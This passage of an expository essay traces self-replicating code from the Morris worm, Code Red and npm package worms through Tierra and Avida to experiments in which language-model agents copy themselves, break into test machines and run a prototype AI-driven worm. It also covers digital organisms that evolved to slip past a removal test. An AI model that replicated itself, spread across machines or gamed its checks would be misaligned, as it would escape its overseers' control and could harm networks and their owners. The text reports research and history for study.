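The spread at PARC was an accident, but Robert Morris wanted his worm to enter machines whose owners had not agreed to it. The best account of his intentions is in *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld his conviction. Morris wanted to show how poor computer network security was. He designed the worm to spread widely without attracting attention, use little computing time and be hard for other programmers to remove.

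Mail logs from Cornell, Morris's university, record either the worm's launch or a final test at 5:02 p.m. on 2 November 1988. According to reports collected in *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), the worm reached Stanford and the RAND Corporation at about 9 p.m., the University of Maryland at 10:54 and Berkeley at 11:00. It ran on only two kinds of computer, and got into them by exploiting flaws in two common programs, guessing passwords, and using links between machines that accepted each other's logins without a password.

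Morris did not want several copies on one machine, because they would slow it down and reveal the worm. Each new copy therefore checked for another copy already running, and if it found one, a random choice determined which of the two would quit. But Morris foresaw that an administrator could run a dummy program that answered like a copy of the worm, causing new arrivals to quit. To prevent this, he made the worm override the check one time in seven.

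Accounts of this rule differ. According to the Second Circuit, the worm copied itself every seventh time it received a response that a machine already had a copy. *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988), which analyzes reconstructed code, reports that each new copy had a one-in-seven chance of skipping the check for existing copies. A copy that skipped the check took no further part in removing duplicates, and Spafford called it "immortal". The court's account is useful for understanding Morris's reasons, but the code is better evidence of what the program did.

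The rule would have done little harm if reinfection had been rare, but Morris badly underestimated how often copies would arrive. A machine that received one new copy a day would gain about one immortal copy a week, and Morris expected ordinary shutdowns, every week or two, to clear these away. If a new copy arrived every ten minutes, the machine would gain about 20 immortal copies a day.

Other flaws made the overload worse. A copy that lost the random choice collected targets and tried a round of password guesses before quitting. If several copies arrived within 5 to 20 seconds of each other, the check could fail and all of them could stay. The check also had a time limit, which a busy machine was more likely to exceed, so each extra copy made the next check more likely to fail. A machine with several copies attacked others faster, since each copy went through its targets in a different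 random order. Some machines slowed to a halt, and others ran out of memory and failed.

The Morris worm destroyed no files. Morris planned for it to spread and stay hidden, but he did not plan the overload, which resulted partly from his precaution against the worm being stopped. Eichin and Rochlis considered reinfection critical to the worm's failure, because it overloaded machines, which led people to notice the worm and fight back. A version that made fewer copies might have lasted longer.

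Morris was sentenced to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. The court held that prosecutors had to prove that he meant to enter the machines without permission, but not that he meant to do damage.

When Morris realised what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard tried to stop the worm. The friend posted an anonymous warning with instructions at 3:34 a.m. on Thursday, but it did not reach the team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) until Saturday morning, probably because a mail computer on the route was offline for most of the crisis. Many sites had turned off their mail to keep the worm out. Eichin and Rochlis thought this was a serious mistake, because the worm had other ways in and the sites cut themselves off from news of the fixes.

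Programmers at Berkeley posted the first fixes before 6 a.m. on Thursday. According to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, most sites were clear of the worm by Friday evening, two days after its release.

The usual figure of 6,000 infected machines began as a guess. On Thursday evening, two MIT officials told a television crew that the internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected about 10% of the 2,000 at MIT. Eichin and Rochlis, who were on the MIT team, call the 10% "a pure guess". Journalists applied that percentage to the whole internet, and some reported the result as "at least 6,000".

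GAO found that nobody had made an official count of infected machines, and noted that other sites did not have the same share of vulnerable machines as MIT. A Harvard researcher who asked users over the network estimated the total at between 1,000 and 3,000. That estimate is also uncertain, because a message from Stanford reported that the worm had reached most of the roughly 2,500 Unix machines on campus. If that was right, Stanford alone would account for a large part of even the higher figure. The Harvard researcher put the cost between $100,000 and $10 million.

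### Code Red and Slammer

By 2001, researchers could measure a worm as it spread. They monitored large blocks of internet addresses that few or no computers used, and recorded which machines tried to connect to them.

Code Red attacked Microsoft's web server software and found its targets by trying internet addresses at random. The version that appeared on 12 July 2001 spread slowly, because every copy started its random number generator from the same value and so tried the same addresses in the same order. On 19 July, a version appeared in which each copy tried a different list. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and claffy, 2002) reports that the two versions were otherwise identical. The new version infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours.

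Slammer attacked Microsoft's database software in January 2003 and spread far faster than Code Red. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) explains that Code Red had to wait for an address to answer before it could send itself. Slammer was only 376 bytes long, so it could send the whole worm to each address it tried and move on without waiting. The paper gives Code Red's doubling time as 37 minutes. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives Slammer's as 8.5 seconds.

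| | Code Red, second version | Slammer |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 19 July 2001 | 25 January 2003 |
| Machines counted | 359,000 | At least 75,000 |
| Early doubling time | 37 minutes | 8.5 seconds |
| Patch available | 23 days earlier | About six months earlier |
| Why growth ended | Its code told it to stop at midnight | It had infected almost every vulnerable machine |

Slammer's scanning rate and the number of vulnerable machines roughly predict how fast it spread. Early on, each copy tried about 4,000 addresses a second out of 4.3 billion. If 75,000 of those belonged to vulnerable machines, one attempt in 57,000 succeeded, so each copy infected a new machine about every 14 seconds. That gives a doubling time of about 10 seconds, close to the measured 8.5. The researchers believed that somewhat more than 75,000 machines were vulnerable, which would explain the small difference.

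Both worms at first followed the logistic curve described earlier. Slammer fell below the curve after about three minutes, because its copies had used up so much network capacity that they slowed each other down. Its traffic overloaded networks, causing cash machines to fail and airlines to cancel flights, although the worm contained no code for doing damage. Nobody identified the author, so it is unclear how much of the disruption was deliberate.

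The author had also made mistakes in the random number generator, so each copy could reach only part of the internet. But the copies started from different values, and together they reached nearly all of it. Anyone testing a single copy would have underestimated how much of the internet the population could reach.

Infected machines remained hard to count. The figure of 359,000 for Code Red is a count of addresses over one day. Over two weeks in August 2001, Moore and colleagues saw about two million addresses sending out the worm, but only 143,000 in the busiest ten minutes. Many internet providers gave a machine a new address each time it connected, so one infected machine could be counted many times. Several machines can also share an address, which can make the count too low.

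### Worms in software packages

Recent worms have spread through code that programmers share. A *package* is ready-made code for use in other programs, and npm is the main public collection of JavaScript packages. In September 2025, a worm named Shai-Hulud infected more than 500 npm packages. A second version infected hundreds more in November.

*Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) describes how such worms spread. When someone installs an infected package, code hidden in it searches the machine for passwords and access keys. If the code finds credentials for publishing packages, it releases infected versions of every package those credentials can publish. Other programmers install those versions, and the cycle repeats. An attacker has to break into the first account, but the worm then spreads without further help.

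The number of new copies each infected machine makes must vary enormously, because most people who install a package publish none of their own, while a few maintain packages with millions of users. Many chains of infection should therefore end early and a few should grow very fast, as in the uneven disease outbreaks discussed earlier.

In August 2026, a worm called ChainDrop began spreading from keyv, an npm package with about 154 million downloads a week. *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), a Russian news report, counted 2,212 infected releases of 444 packages. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, published the same day, gave a package count about three times as high. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the affected packages had more than two billion installs a month.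 That figure does not measure how many machines the worm infected, because many of the installs would have been of clean versions and automated systems install the same package repeatedly.

ChainDrop also added itself to the settings of programming tools, including the AI coding assistants Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, to stay on a machine after the first infection.

npm is much more centrally controlled than the internet of 1988 was. GitHub, which runs npm, can delete an infected release for everyone at once. After the first Shai-Hulud outbreak, it removed hundreds of packages and announced tighter rules for publishing. It also encouraged "trusted publishing", in which an automated build system proves its identity, so that developers do not need to keep a long-lived key that a worm could steal. ChainDrop's attackers got around this protection by breaking into keyv's build process and publishing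 the first infected release through trusted publishing.

Package worms can also return after long gaps. Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reported in September 2026 that the security company Aikido had found a known Shai-Hulud program in four new npm releases, 111 days after the last detection. A worm can survive such a gap with no running copies if a file remains somewhere and someone or something releases it again. Later that month, another worm hit npm and PyPI, the main package collection for Python, at the same time. Antipov (2026), in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI*, noted that this worm ran only when someone ran the infected code, not during installation.

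### What ended the outbreaks

Slammer stopped spreading because it had almost no vulnerable machines left to infect. Many network operators blocked its traffic within an hour, but Moore and colleagues found that the blocking came too late to limit the spread and only reduced the load on networks.

In the earlier calculation, a machine that infects another every 14 seconds and stays online for an hour infects about 250 others while most vulnerable machines are still uninfected, so R is about 250. To bring R below 1 by patching, defenders would have to protect more than 99.6% of vulnerable machines. Otherwise, they would have to disconnect infected machines within about 14 seconds on average, which only an automatic defence could do.

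Code Red's first big outbreak ended because the worm was programmed to stop spreading on the 20th of the month and attack the White House website. It began to spread again on 1 August, and researchers had seen about 275,000 infected addresses by midnight. Restarting a machine removed the worm, which existed only in memory, but an unpatched machine could be reinfected. On 19 July the worm produced so much traffic that many machines were infected while their owners were installing the patch.

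Moore and colleagues tested random samples of the machines infected in July to see whether their owners had patched the flaw. Despite wide news coverage, the patched share rose by only about 1.5% a day in the last week of July. After the worm returned in August, the share rose from 32% to 64%. It also varied greatly between countries, from 66% in Britain to 13% in China in mid-August. Patching could thus remove many of a worm's potential hosts in one country but few in another.

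A kill switch can work much faster, as at PARC, but only if it is already in the program. WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded payment in May 2017, looked up a specific web address and stopped if it got an answer. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered the address while studying the worm, without knowing that this would stop it. Researchers soon found versions without the check. An author who wants a worm to last has no reason to include a switch that others can use.

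Conficker appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows machines, although Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier. Each day the infected machines generated a list of 250 web addresses and contacted them for new instructions. Technology companies, researchers and organisations that manage domain names formed the Conficker Working Group, which registered the addresses before the worm's creators could use them. The creators then released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, and the group persuaded domain registries in more than a hundred countries and territories to help block them.

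This largely kept the attackers from controlling the infected machines, but it did not remove the worm. Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten examined the records in 2015 and found nearly a million machines still infected after six years, although the attackers had abandoned them. The infections disappeared even more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP, and national clean-up centres had made no visible difference. A worm that has almost stopped spreading can therefore last for years if nobody removes the old copies.

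### Whether worms evolve

Copies within a single release of Code Red or Slammer had almost no heritable differences, so these outbreaks grew without selection. Copying errors do occur, but they usually break the program. The suspected error at PARC left a copy that could crash machines but not start new working segments.

People made the changes that helped these worms spread. Someone altered how Code Red chose its targets, and the worm went from a minor nuisance to a global outbreak. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* notes that Slammer's author borrowed code that someone else had published to show how to exploit the flaw the worm used.

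Selection can act once several versions of a worm are circulating. The two versions of Code Red differed in a feature that each passed to its copies, and the faster one soon made up nearly the whole population. This meets the definition of selection, but it was a single step between two variants that people had written. A long series of improvements required worm writers to keep studying what had worked and releasing new versions. That process is more like the work of the browser makers in Hendrycks's example than the evolution of tumour cells.

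Names and shared targets can also make unrelated worms seem related. CodeRedII appeared in August 2001 and exploited the same flaw as Code Red, but it was an unrelated program named after text in its code. TechRadar calls ChainDrop a variant of Shai-Hulud, whereas *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* calls it a new worm and lists several differences. Only a detailed comparison of the code could show how much ChainDrop inherited from Shai-Hulud.

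Some malicious programs are designed to vary on their own. *Polymorphic* viruses scramble each copy differently so that antivirus software won't recognize it. A copy with a good disguise usually doesn't pass it on, however, because its own copies get new ones. Little of the variation is therefore heritable, so the disguises don't improve over time.

*Darwin Inside the Machines* (2008), by Dimitris Iliopoulos, Christoph Adami and Péter Ször, argues that malicious software could come to undergo Darwinian evolution, as distinct from changes made by programmers. Such software already copies itself, and antivirus software removes some variants more readily than others. The main obstacle is a shortage of heritable changes that leave the program working, because a random change to ordinary machine code is far more likely to break a worm than to improve it.

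In a 2009 experiment, Sadia Noreen and colleagues got round this obstacle. They described worms from the Bagle family by their features, then had a program mutate and recombine these descriptions and turn the results back into code. The program produced both known and new variants. The researchers selected which variants to keep, so the experiment is weak evidence of what would happen on the open internet. The prototype worms driven by language models, described in a later section, offer another way round the obstacle, since a model can rewrite code and keep it working.

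There is also evidence of heritable changes that nobody planned. In the 1990s, many viruses spread through Microsoft Word documents as sets of small programs called macros. The antivirus researcher Vesselin Bontchev described how two viruses in the same document could exchange macros, a form of *horizontal transfer*, which is the passing of traits between individuals that are not parent and offspring. Word also sometimes damaged a macro without stopping the virus from copying itself. The altered viruses passed these changes on, but these cases do not show that the changes helped the viruses spread.

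In 2012, the security company Bitdefender reported about 40,000 accidental hybrids of worms and viruses among 10 million infected files. A hybrid forms when a virus that infects program files reaches a machine that already has a worm. The virus infects the worm's file like any other, and when the worm next copies itself, it copies the virus too. The hybrid can then spread by both the worm's methods and the virus's.

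Bitdefender's figure, 0.4% of the files, could reflect thousands of separate accidents or a few hybrids that copied themselves many times. Only the second would suggest that the hybrids replicated successfully. Even then, researchers would have to track the hybrids over time and compare them with their parent programs to show that the combination gave them an advantage.

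## Controlled experiments with microbes and digital organisms

In the laboratory, researchers can choose the founding organism or program, repeat the experiment under the same conditions, and compare the descendants with their ancestors. Nobody made that comparison for Bitdefender's hybrids. With computer programs, researchers can also record the parent of every copy. They can rarely do any of this with field and clinical records. Doctors usually find a tumour years after its first cell appeared, and researchers can't rerun the cane toad's invasion of Australia.

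These experiments mainly use bacteria, which go through many generations in a week, and *digital organisms*, which are small programs that copy themselves inside a simulated computer.

### Cooperation and collapse in bacterial mats

In 2003, Katrina Rainey and Paul Rainey, the biologist who later compared self-replicating AI to invasive organisms, published an experiment in which they grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in unshaken tubes of broth. Oxygen soon ran short below the surface. The ancestral cells live separately in the broth. Some mutants make too much of a sticky polymer, so their daughter cells stay attached after dividing. These cells form a mat at the surface, where there is oxygen.

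Making the glue slowed the mat-forming cells' growth to about 80% of the ancestral cells' rate in the first 24 hours, while food and oxygen were plentiful. Once oxygen became scarce, access to the surface more than made up for the slower growth, and mat-formers could spread from a single mutant.

The researchers then started new tubes with only mat-forming cells and followed them for ten days. By the fifth day, mutants had appeared that no longer stuck together. In a separate test, these non-cooperating cells at first did better alongside mat-formers than without them, because they could sit in the mat and use its oxygen without using resources to make the glue.

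By the third day of that test, 24% of the cells in the mats were non-cooperators. To measure the damage, the researchers loaded glass beads onto mats until the mats gave way. Cooperator-only mats held 432 milligrams on average, and mixed mats held 79. Mixed mats collapsed abruptly after the fourth day. Cooperator-only mats declined gradually but eventually grew too heavy and sank, so the non-cooperators hastened a collapse that would probably have come anyway.

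A variant gained an advantage inside a group and weakened the group, as a tumour cell does when it escapes the controls on its tissue. But the bacteria survived, and new mat-formers evolved after each collapse.

Selection between groups can change this outcome. In *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity* (2014), Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues made the non-cooperators part of a life cycle. Each mat had to last six days and produce some non-cooperating cells. Those cells then had three days to produce new mat-formers, one of which founded the next mat. In the first experiment, all 120 lines had died out by the sixth round, mostly because the mats did not produce enough non-cooperators in time.

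The researchers then divided 120 lines into 15 populations of eight. Whenever a line failed, they replaced it with a copy of a surviving line from the same population. After ten rounds, all 15 populations still had living lines. The evolved lines produced more new mats than their ancestors had, although each mat contained fewer cells. Selection among mats favoured traits that reduced the number of cells. This did not happen when the researchers let only mat-formers start new mats.

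Kuemmerli and colleagues (2010) tested a different way of protecting cooperators in a related bacterium, whose cells release a shared substance for collecting iron. Cooperators did well only when the researchers repressed competition between them and non-cooperators. In both studies, the researchers imposed the conditions that favoured cooperation, so the results do not show how often such conditions arise naturally.

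### Parasites in Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs compete for memory and processing time. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991), he wrote that computer worms can copy themselves but are unlikely to evolve. To get round the fragility of ordinary machine code, he designed a more forgiving language with only 32 instructions. He also wrote the first program, which was 80 instructions long and copied itself as follows:

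1. It searched the memory for the patterns that marked its own beginning and end, and subtracted one address from the other to get its length.
2. It reserved an empty block of memory of that length.
3. It ran its copying procedure, a loop that copied one instruction at a time into the new block.
4. It split off the copy, which received its own simulated processor, and returned to step 2.

The memory held about 60,000 instructions. Once the founder's descendants filled 80% of it, the system began deleting programs, mostly starting with the oldest or those that had made the most errors. It also flipped a bit about once in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Programs could not overwrite each other, but they could read and run each other's code.

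In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray shows how a single flipped bit could create a parasite. The flip changed the pattern that marked the start of the copying procedure into the pattern that marked the end of the program. The mutant therefore measured its length as 45 instructions and copied only those, so its offspring had no copying procedure. The offspring could not copy itself alone, but its search for the missing procedure could lead to the one in a neighbouring program, which would then copy the parasite. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million steps of a run.

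The parasites did not damage their hosts directly, but they were shorter and so took less time to copy, and they competed with the hosts for space. When hosts became scarce, many parasites could no longer find a copying procedure, and the hosts recovered. With mutation switched off, the numbers of both rose and fell in cycles. The parasite's R therefore depended on how many hosts were nearby.

In some runs of Tierra, the hosts became resistant to parasites. A parasite measured its size and position only once and then relied on the stored values. According to an account in the archive of the arts festival Ars Electronica, resistant hosts did not store these values and measured themselves again each time, so a parasite that ran their code lost its own values. A 51-instruction parasite later overcame the resistance of one 79-instruction host, although 14 other parasites of the same length had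 failed against it.

Other hosts used the parasites' processing time to copy themselves. When a parasite ran such a host's code, the code replaced the parasite's stored size and position with the host's, and from then on the parasite's processor made copies of the host. These hosts drove the parasites extinct. Their descendants included programs that could copy themselves only when next to similar programs. Cheats 27 instructions long then invaded these groups, much as non-cooperating cells invade a bacterial mat.

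Parasites arise in a similar way in test tubes of RNA. *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution* reports that they inevitably appear in even the simplest replicating systems, when some molecules lose a function. In *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, the parasites are shortened RNAs that have lost the gene for the copying enzyme and depend on complete RNAs to supply it. A replicator can therefore become a parasite by losing part of itself, which is much easier than gaining a new ability.

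Ray also ran Tierra several times, changing only the starting value of the random number generator. The settings favoured short programs, and the programs shrank, but different runs got stuck at different lengths. The shortest program had 22 instructions, while other runs stopped at 27 or 30. The 22-instruction program needed 146 steps to copy itself, compared with 839 for the founder. Selection made copying faster, but chance affected how much faster, as it affected how far the bean beetles spread.

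### The removal test in Avida

Tierra inspired a similar system called Avida, which *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life* dates to 1993. An organism in Avida receives extra processing time if it carries out certain calculations, so it can copy itself faster. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to study how organisms come to tolerate frequent mutations, and did not want improvements in copying speed to confuse the results. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes his attempts to prevent such improvements.

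Ofria made the system pause at every mutation and measure how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment. The system deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent and kept the rest. This should have stopped copying rates from rising, and at first it did, but later they began to rise again.

The test environment always supplied the same input numbers. Some mutants stopped copying themselves when they received those numbers, so they passed the test. In the main population, where the inputs varied, they copied themselves faster than their parents did.

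Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs like those in the main population. This helped, but copying rates still rose, because organisms evolved that did the useful calculations only some of the time. A mutant that did them half the time had a 50% chance of passing. If it passed, its exact copies were not tested, because the system tested only new mutants.

His third method worked. He tracked copying rates along each line of descent and removed any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors. A fast lineage could no longer escape removal by passing a separate test or getting lucky once.

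Each organism was a short list of instructions, with no representation of Ofria, the test or its own future. Random mutations produced programs that behaved differently on different inputs. The test deleted fast copiers except those that happened to copy slowly while it was measuring them, so those spread. This is the same process as in the earlier calculation of partial control.

The language usually used to describe these experiments makes this easy to forget. Lehman and colleagues compare the test to a predator and write that the organisms learned to "play dumb". Hayles, a literary scholar, argues that accounts of Tierra mix what the programs do with human-like interpretations so thoroughly that readers cannot separate the two.

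Rainey used the Avida case as a warning about self-replicating AI, but his account ends with the failure of the second method. The full story also shows that a persistent researcher could close the loophole. However, that story is a first-hand anecdote, with no figures for how often the evasion evolved or how long it took.

Even when people control selection, it favours whatever scores well on their test, which may differ from what they want. In a project to repair faulty software by evolution, candidate programs scored well if their output matched correct answers stored in files. Lehman and colleagues report that one candidate deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave perfect scores to it and to other candidates.

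### Self-copying programs from random code

Ray started Tierra with a program that could already copy itself. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such programs would arise from random code. Its experiments usually began with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes, and only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions.

In each round, or *epoch*, the system joined strings in random pairs, ran each joined string as a program for up to about 8,000 steps, then split it again. Some instructions copied a byte from one place in the joined string to another, so a program could overwrite its partner. The researchers set no goal and gave no rewards. To detect a takeover, they checked how well the population compressed, since many copies of one string compress to a small size.

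| Starting conditions | Length of run | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings, with mutation | 16,000 epochs | 40% |
| Random strings, no mutation and a fixed pattern of pairings | 16,000 epochs | About 50% |
| Random strings, with mutation | 128 epochs | 0.3% |
| Random strings plus one handwritten replicator | 128 epochs | 22% |

The last row shows that even a working replicator often fails to spread, at least in a short run. Lone founders in the branching process often fail to spread too. When the replicator came second in a pair, the other string's code ran first and could destroy it.

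Whether replicators arose depended heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth that allowed a single byte to copy itself, replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. Replicators also arose in code for the Z80, a real microprocessor. None arose in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, even after billions of program runs, although handwritten replicators spread quickly when the researchers added them. The shortest replicator they could write was 60 bytes long in SUBLEQ and 25 bytes in a modified version of it. The first replicators in the other languages were much shorter.

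*Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) reports a similar dependence in Avida. Avida's designers had assumed that random code would almost never contain a replicator, but researchers using a later instruction set found replicators among random sequences.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and each other, not simply through random mutation. Researchers from the same Google team have since revised this conclusion. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect a single replicator before it takes over. The researchers run a program beside random bytes, run the result again beside new random bytes, and check after five rounds whether most of the original program remains.

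When programs interacted, the first replicator appeared after about 5 million programs on average, compared with about 29 million for uniformly random strings. Giving each byte an even chance of being an instruction reduced the number of random strings needed to about 450,000. Also favouring a byte value that helped line up the copying positions reduced it to about 94,000. Biased random sampling can therefore find replicators faster than interaction does, but replicators need interaction to spread. When the researchers limited how far programs could build on pieces they had already copied, replicators still appeared but did not take over.

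In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) started with about 524,000 random 32-byte Z80 programs and tested whether each could calculate a given formula. Success raised a program's chance of interacting with another from 30% to as much as 100%, but the program still had to copy itself. Over a million epochs, programs evolved that could both calculate the formula and copy themselves.

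The first replicators to spread reduced the number of tasks the population solved, because they needed all 32 bytes for copying and overwrote programs that could do the calculations. The number recovered when a later type of replicator took over. This type used the Z80's block-copy instruction, so it needed only a few bytes for copying and had room for other code. When the researchers removed that instruction and its close relatives from the language, another efficient copying method still evolved, but it took over more slowly.

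In a minority of runs, programs also evolved to behave differently during the test, as Ofria's had. To discourage long calculations, the researchers had made successful programs less likely to interact the more steps they used. One memory slot held the input during the test, so it was usually not zero, but it was always zero when programs interacted. Some programs evolved to stop early only when the slot was not zero, which saved steps in the test without interrupting copying later. Unlike in Avida, this did not help them avoid deletion, but it too arose from a difference between the test and normal conditions that the researchers had not meant to matter.

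### How far the results apply

The digital replicators in these experiments are tiny. One flipped bit can turn an 80-instruction program into a parasite, and a random string of 64 bytes has a small but measurable chance of copying itself. Neither rate applies to an AI agent, which depends on a large model and on instructions that may run to thousands of words. Rainey also notes that digital organisms are far simpler than current AI systems. However, the processes do not depend on size. A longer program can also lose a part and rely on another program to supply it, or behave differently in a test.

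Researchers also built these worlds to make copying possible. Ray let programs run their neighbours' code, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues let programs overwrite their partners. However, *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life* reports that populations quickly died out in an earlier simulated world where programs overwrote their neighbours while copying themselves. Ordinary computers, by contrast, restrict which programs can read or change others. Ray kept his organisms on a simulated machine partly because evolving programs might be hard to eradicate from real computers.

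Almost nobody in these experiments acted as a defender. Nobody tried to save the mats or remove Tierra's parasites. Ofria came closest, and he could pause the world at every mutation and inspect each new variant, which no network administrator can do. But he worked alone against organisms in a single system, whereas people defending real networks can share information, change the law or cut off a supplier. His three attempts are too few to predict who would win such a contest.

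The published cases also overrepresent surprising results. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and call the collection a "greatest hits". Ray describes resistance and cheating in particular runs but does not estimate how often they would occur. Experiments that report every run, such as those with random code, better indicate how often something happens, and they include many failures.

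## Controlled experiments with language-model agents

Since 2024, researchers have tested whether language-model agents can copy themselves on ordinary computers, which, unlike the worlds built for digital organisms, were not designed to make copying easy. Other experiments have tested whether changes pass from copy to copy, whether behaviour spreads between agents, and whether selection acts on them.

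### Copying on instruction

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) made an early claim that agents could copy themselves from start to finish. The researchers told agents to "replicate yourself" and then did not intervene. An agent running on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in five of ten trials, and one running on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B succeeded in nine of ten.

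*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 32 systems, each combining a different model with the same general-purpose agent program. The prompt began "Replicate yourself as a new running instance in the allocated container". It also gave the agent an address and credentials for obtaining the container, a lightweight virtual machine on the same physical server. The researchers didn't tell the agent how to copy itself, and they left some necessary software off its installation list. A trial succeeded if the new model and agent program were both running and the copy answered a greeting. The time limit was two hours for larger models and 40 minutes for smaller ones.

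Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials. The best two succeeded in seven, and a model with 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in three. Models with higher scores on a general test of ability tended to do better.

With only ten trials, a system that succeeded seven times could have a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 90%. A system that copies itself in a quarter of attempts would still fail all ten trials about one time in 18, so some of the other 21 systems may also have been able to copy themselves.

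Pan and colleagues supplied the target machine, which made replication easier. Black, Stickland and colleagues created RepliBench, a set of tests that divides replication into 86 smaller tasks, such as obtaining resources and staying in operation for long periods. The five leading models they tested completed many of these tasks but did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating on their own.

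### Copies that copy again

A replicator's copies must be able to make further copies, and exchanging a greeting with a copy doesn't test this. Air and colleagues tested it by having agents break into a second machine, install a model there and start it. They gave the target a single deliberate weakness and no defences, and told the agents its name. In the main experiments, the two machines were containers on an isolated network.

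| Model running the agent | Model it copied | Runs without a refusal | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 47 of 124 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 31 of 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 48 of 59 | 16 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 of 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 of 40 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 of 82 | 12 (33%) |

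The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused the task. Counting refusals as failures lowers GPT-5.4's rate to 15% and Qwen3.5-122B's to 7%. The agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had no access to Claude's weights, so its 81% is the rate at which it installed a Qwen model, not a copy of itself. The result shows how well a stronger model can do the work and how fast this skill has improved, since Claude Opus 4 managed only 6% nine months earlier.

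To test whether copies could copy themselves again, Air and colleagues saved the state of machines where copying had succeeded and launched new attacks from those saved states. Qwen3.5-122B's success rate fell from 19% at the first step to 9% at the second and 6% at the third. With one attempt at each step, a chain of three copies would succeed about one time in 1,000.

In a separate test, Qwen3.6-27B completed such a chain from a single prompt across four rented machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy passed the prompt on to the next. The researchers had set up the machines so that each could find the next under the same name. They ended the test after three copies.

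These chains show that copies can themselves replicate, but they don't provide an estimate of R outside the laboratory. Each copy had only one target, so R could not exceed 1. At a 6% success rate, each copy would need about 17 similar targets for R to reach 1. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle in practice would be finding vulnerable machines with suitable chips.

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a prototype worm on many possible targets. The worm uses an openly available language model that fits on one graphics chip. When it infects a machine with such a chip, it starts another copy of the model there. Copies of the worm on weaker machines send their requests to that model.

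Guan and colleagues ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated virtual network of 33 machines with common security flaws. Nobody helped it during the runs. On average it copied itself to 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network, and the longest line of descent reached seven generations. Before the runs, the researchers wrote a program that divides the work into stages, records what the worm has found and supplies technical knowledge that a small model lacks. They left out features that would hide the worm, built in limits on its spread and withheld details from the published paper.

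Growing from one machine to about 21 in a week means doubling every day and a half or so on average, compared with every 8.5 seconds for Slammer. But the prototype is more flexible than Slammer, which depended on one flaw. It works out an approach for each machine, so patching a single flaw would not stop it. A copy can treat a new machine differently without having inherited any change, so this flexibility isn't evolution.

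In a study for the AI company Anthropic, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested self-replication on less specialised hardware. A model with 9 billion weights got another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion weights could complete many of the steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. A larger open model, GLM-5.2, completed the whole process in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman predicted that the smaller models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

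华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese news report on the study, describes a test in which GLM-5.2 had to spread a model with 8 billion weights across eight machines on an isolated network. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five runs and seven in the other. The researchers had removed some of the security steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters report.

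According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), critics objected that the experiments did not show self-replication because the model in control ran elsewhere. The objection seems right for the GLM-5.2 test. As with Claude Opus 4.6, a strong model installed a weaker one that could not yet have done the same job reliably. The test is better evidence that setting up a model on unfamiliar machines is no longer much of an obstacle.

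Copies would also run slowly on cheap hardware. In another experiment that 华尔街见闻 describes, the researchers themselves split a model with 26 billion weights across 15 television boxes costing $55 each. Together they produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes. Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to take days to double, but point out that defenders could not shut it off from a central point.

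### Copying without an instruction

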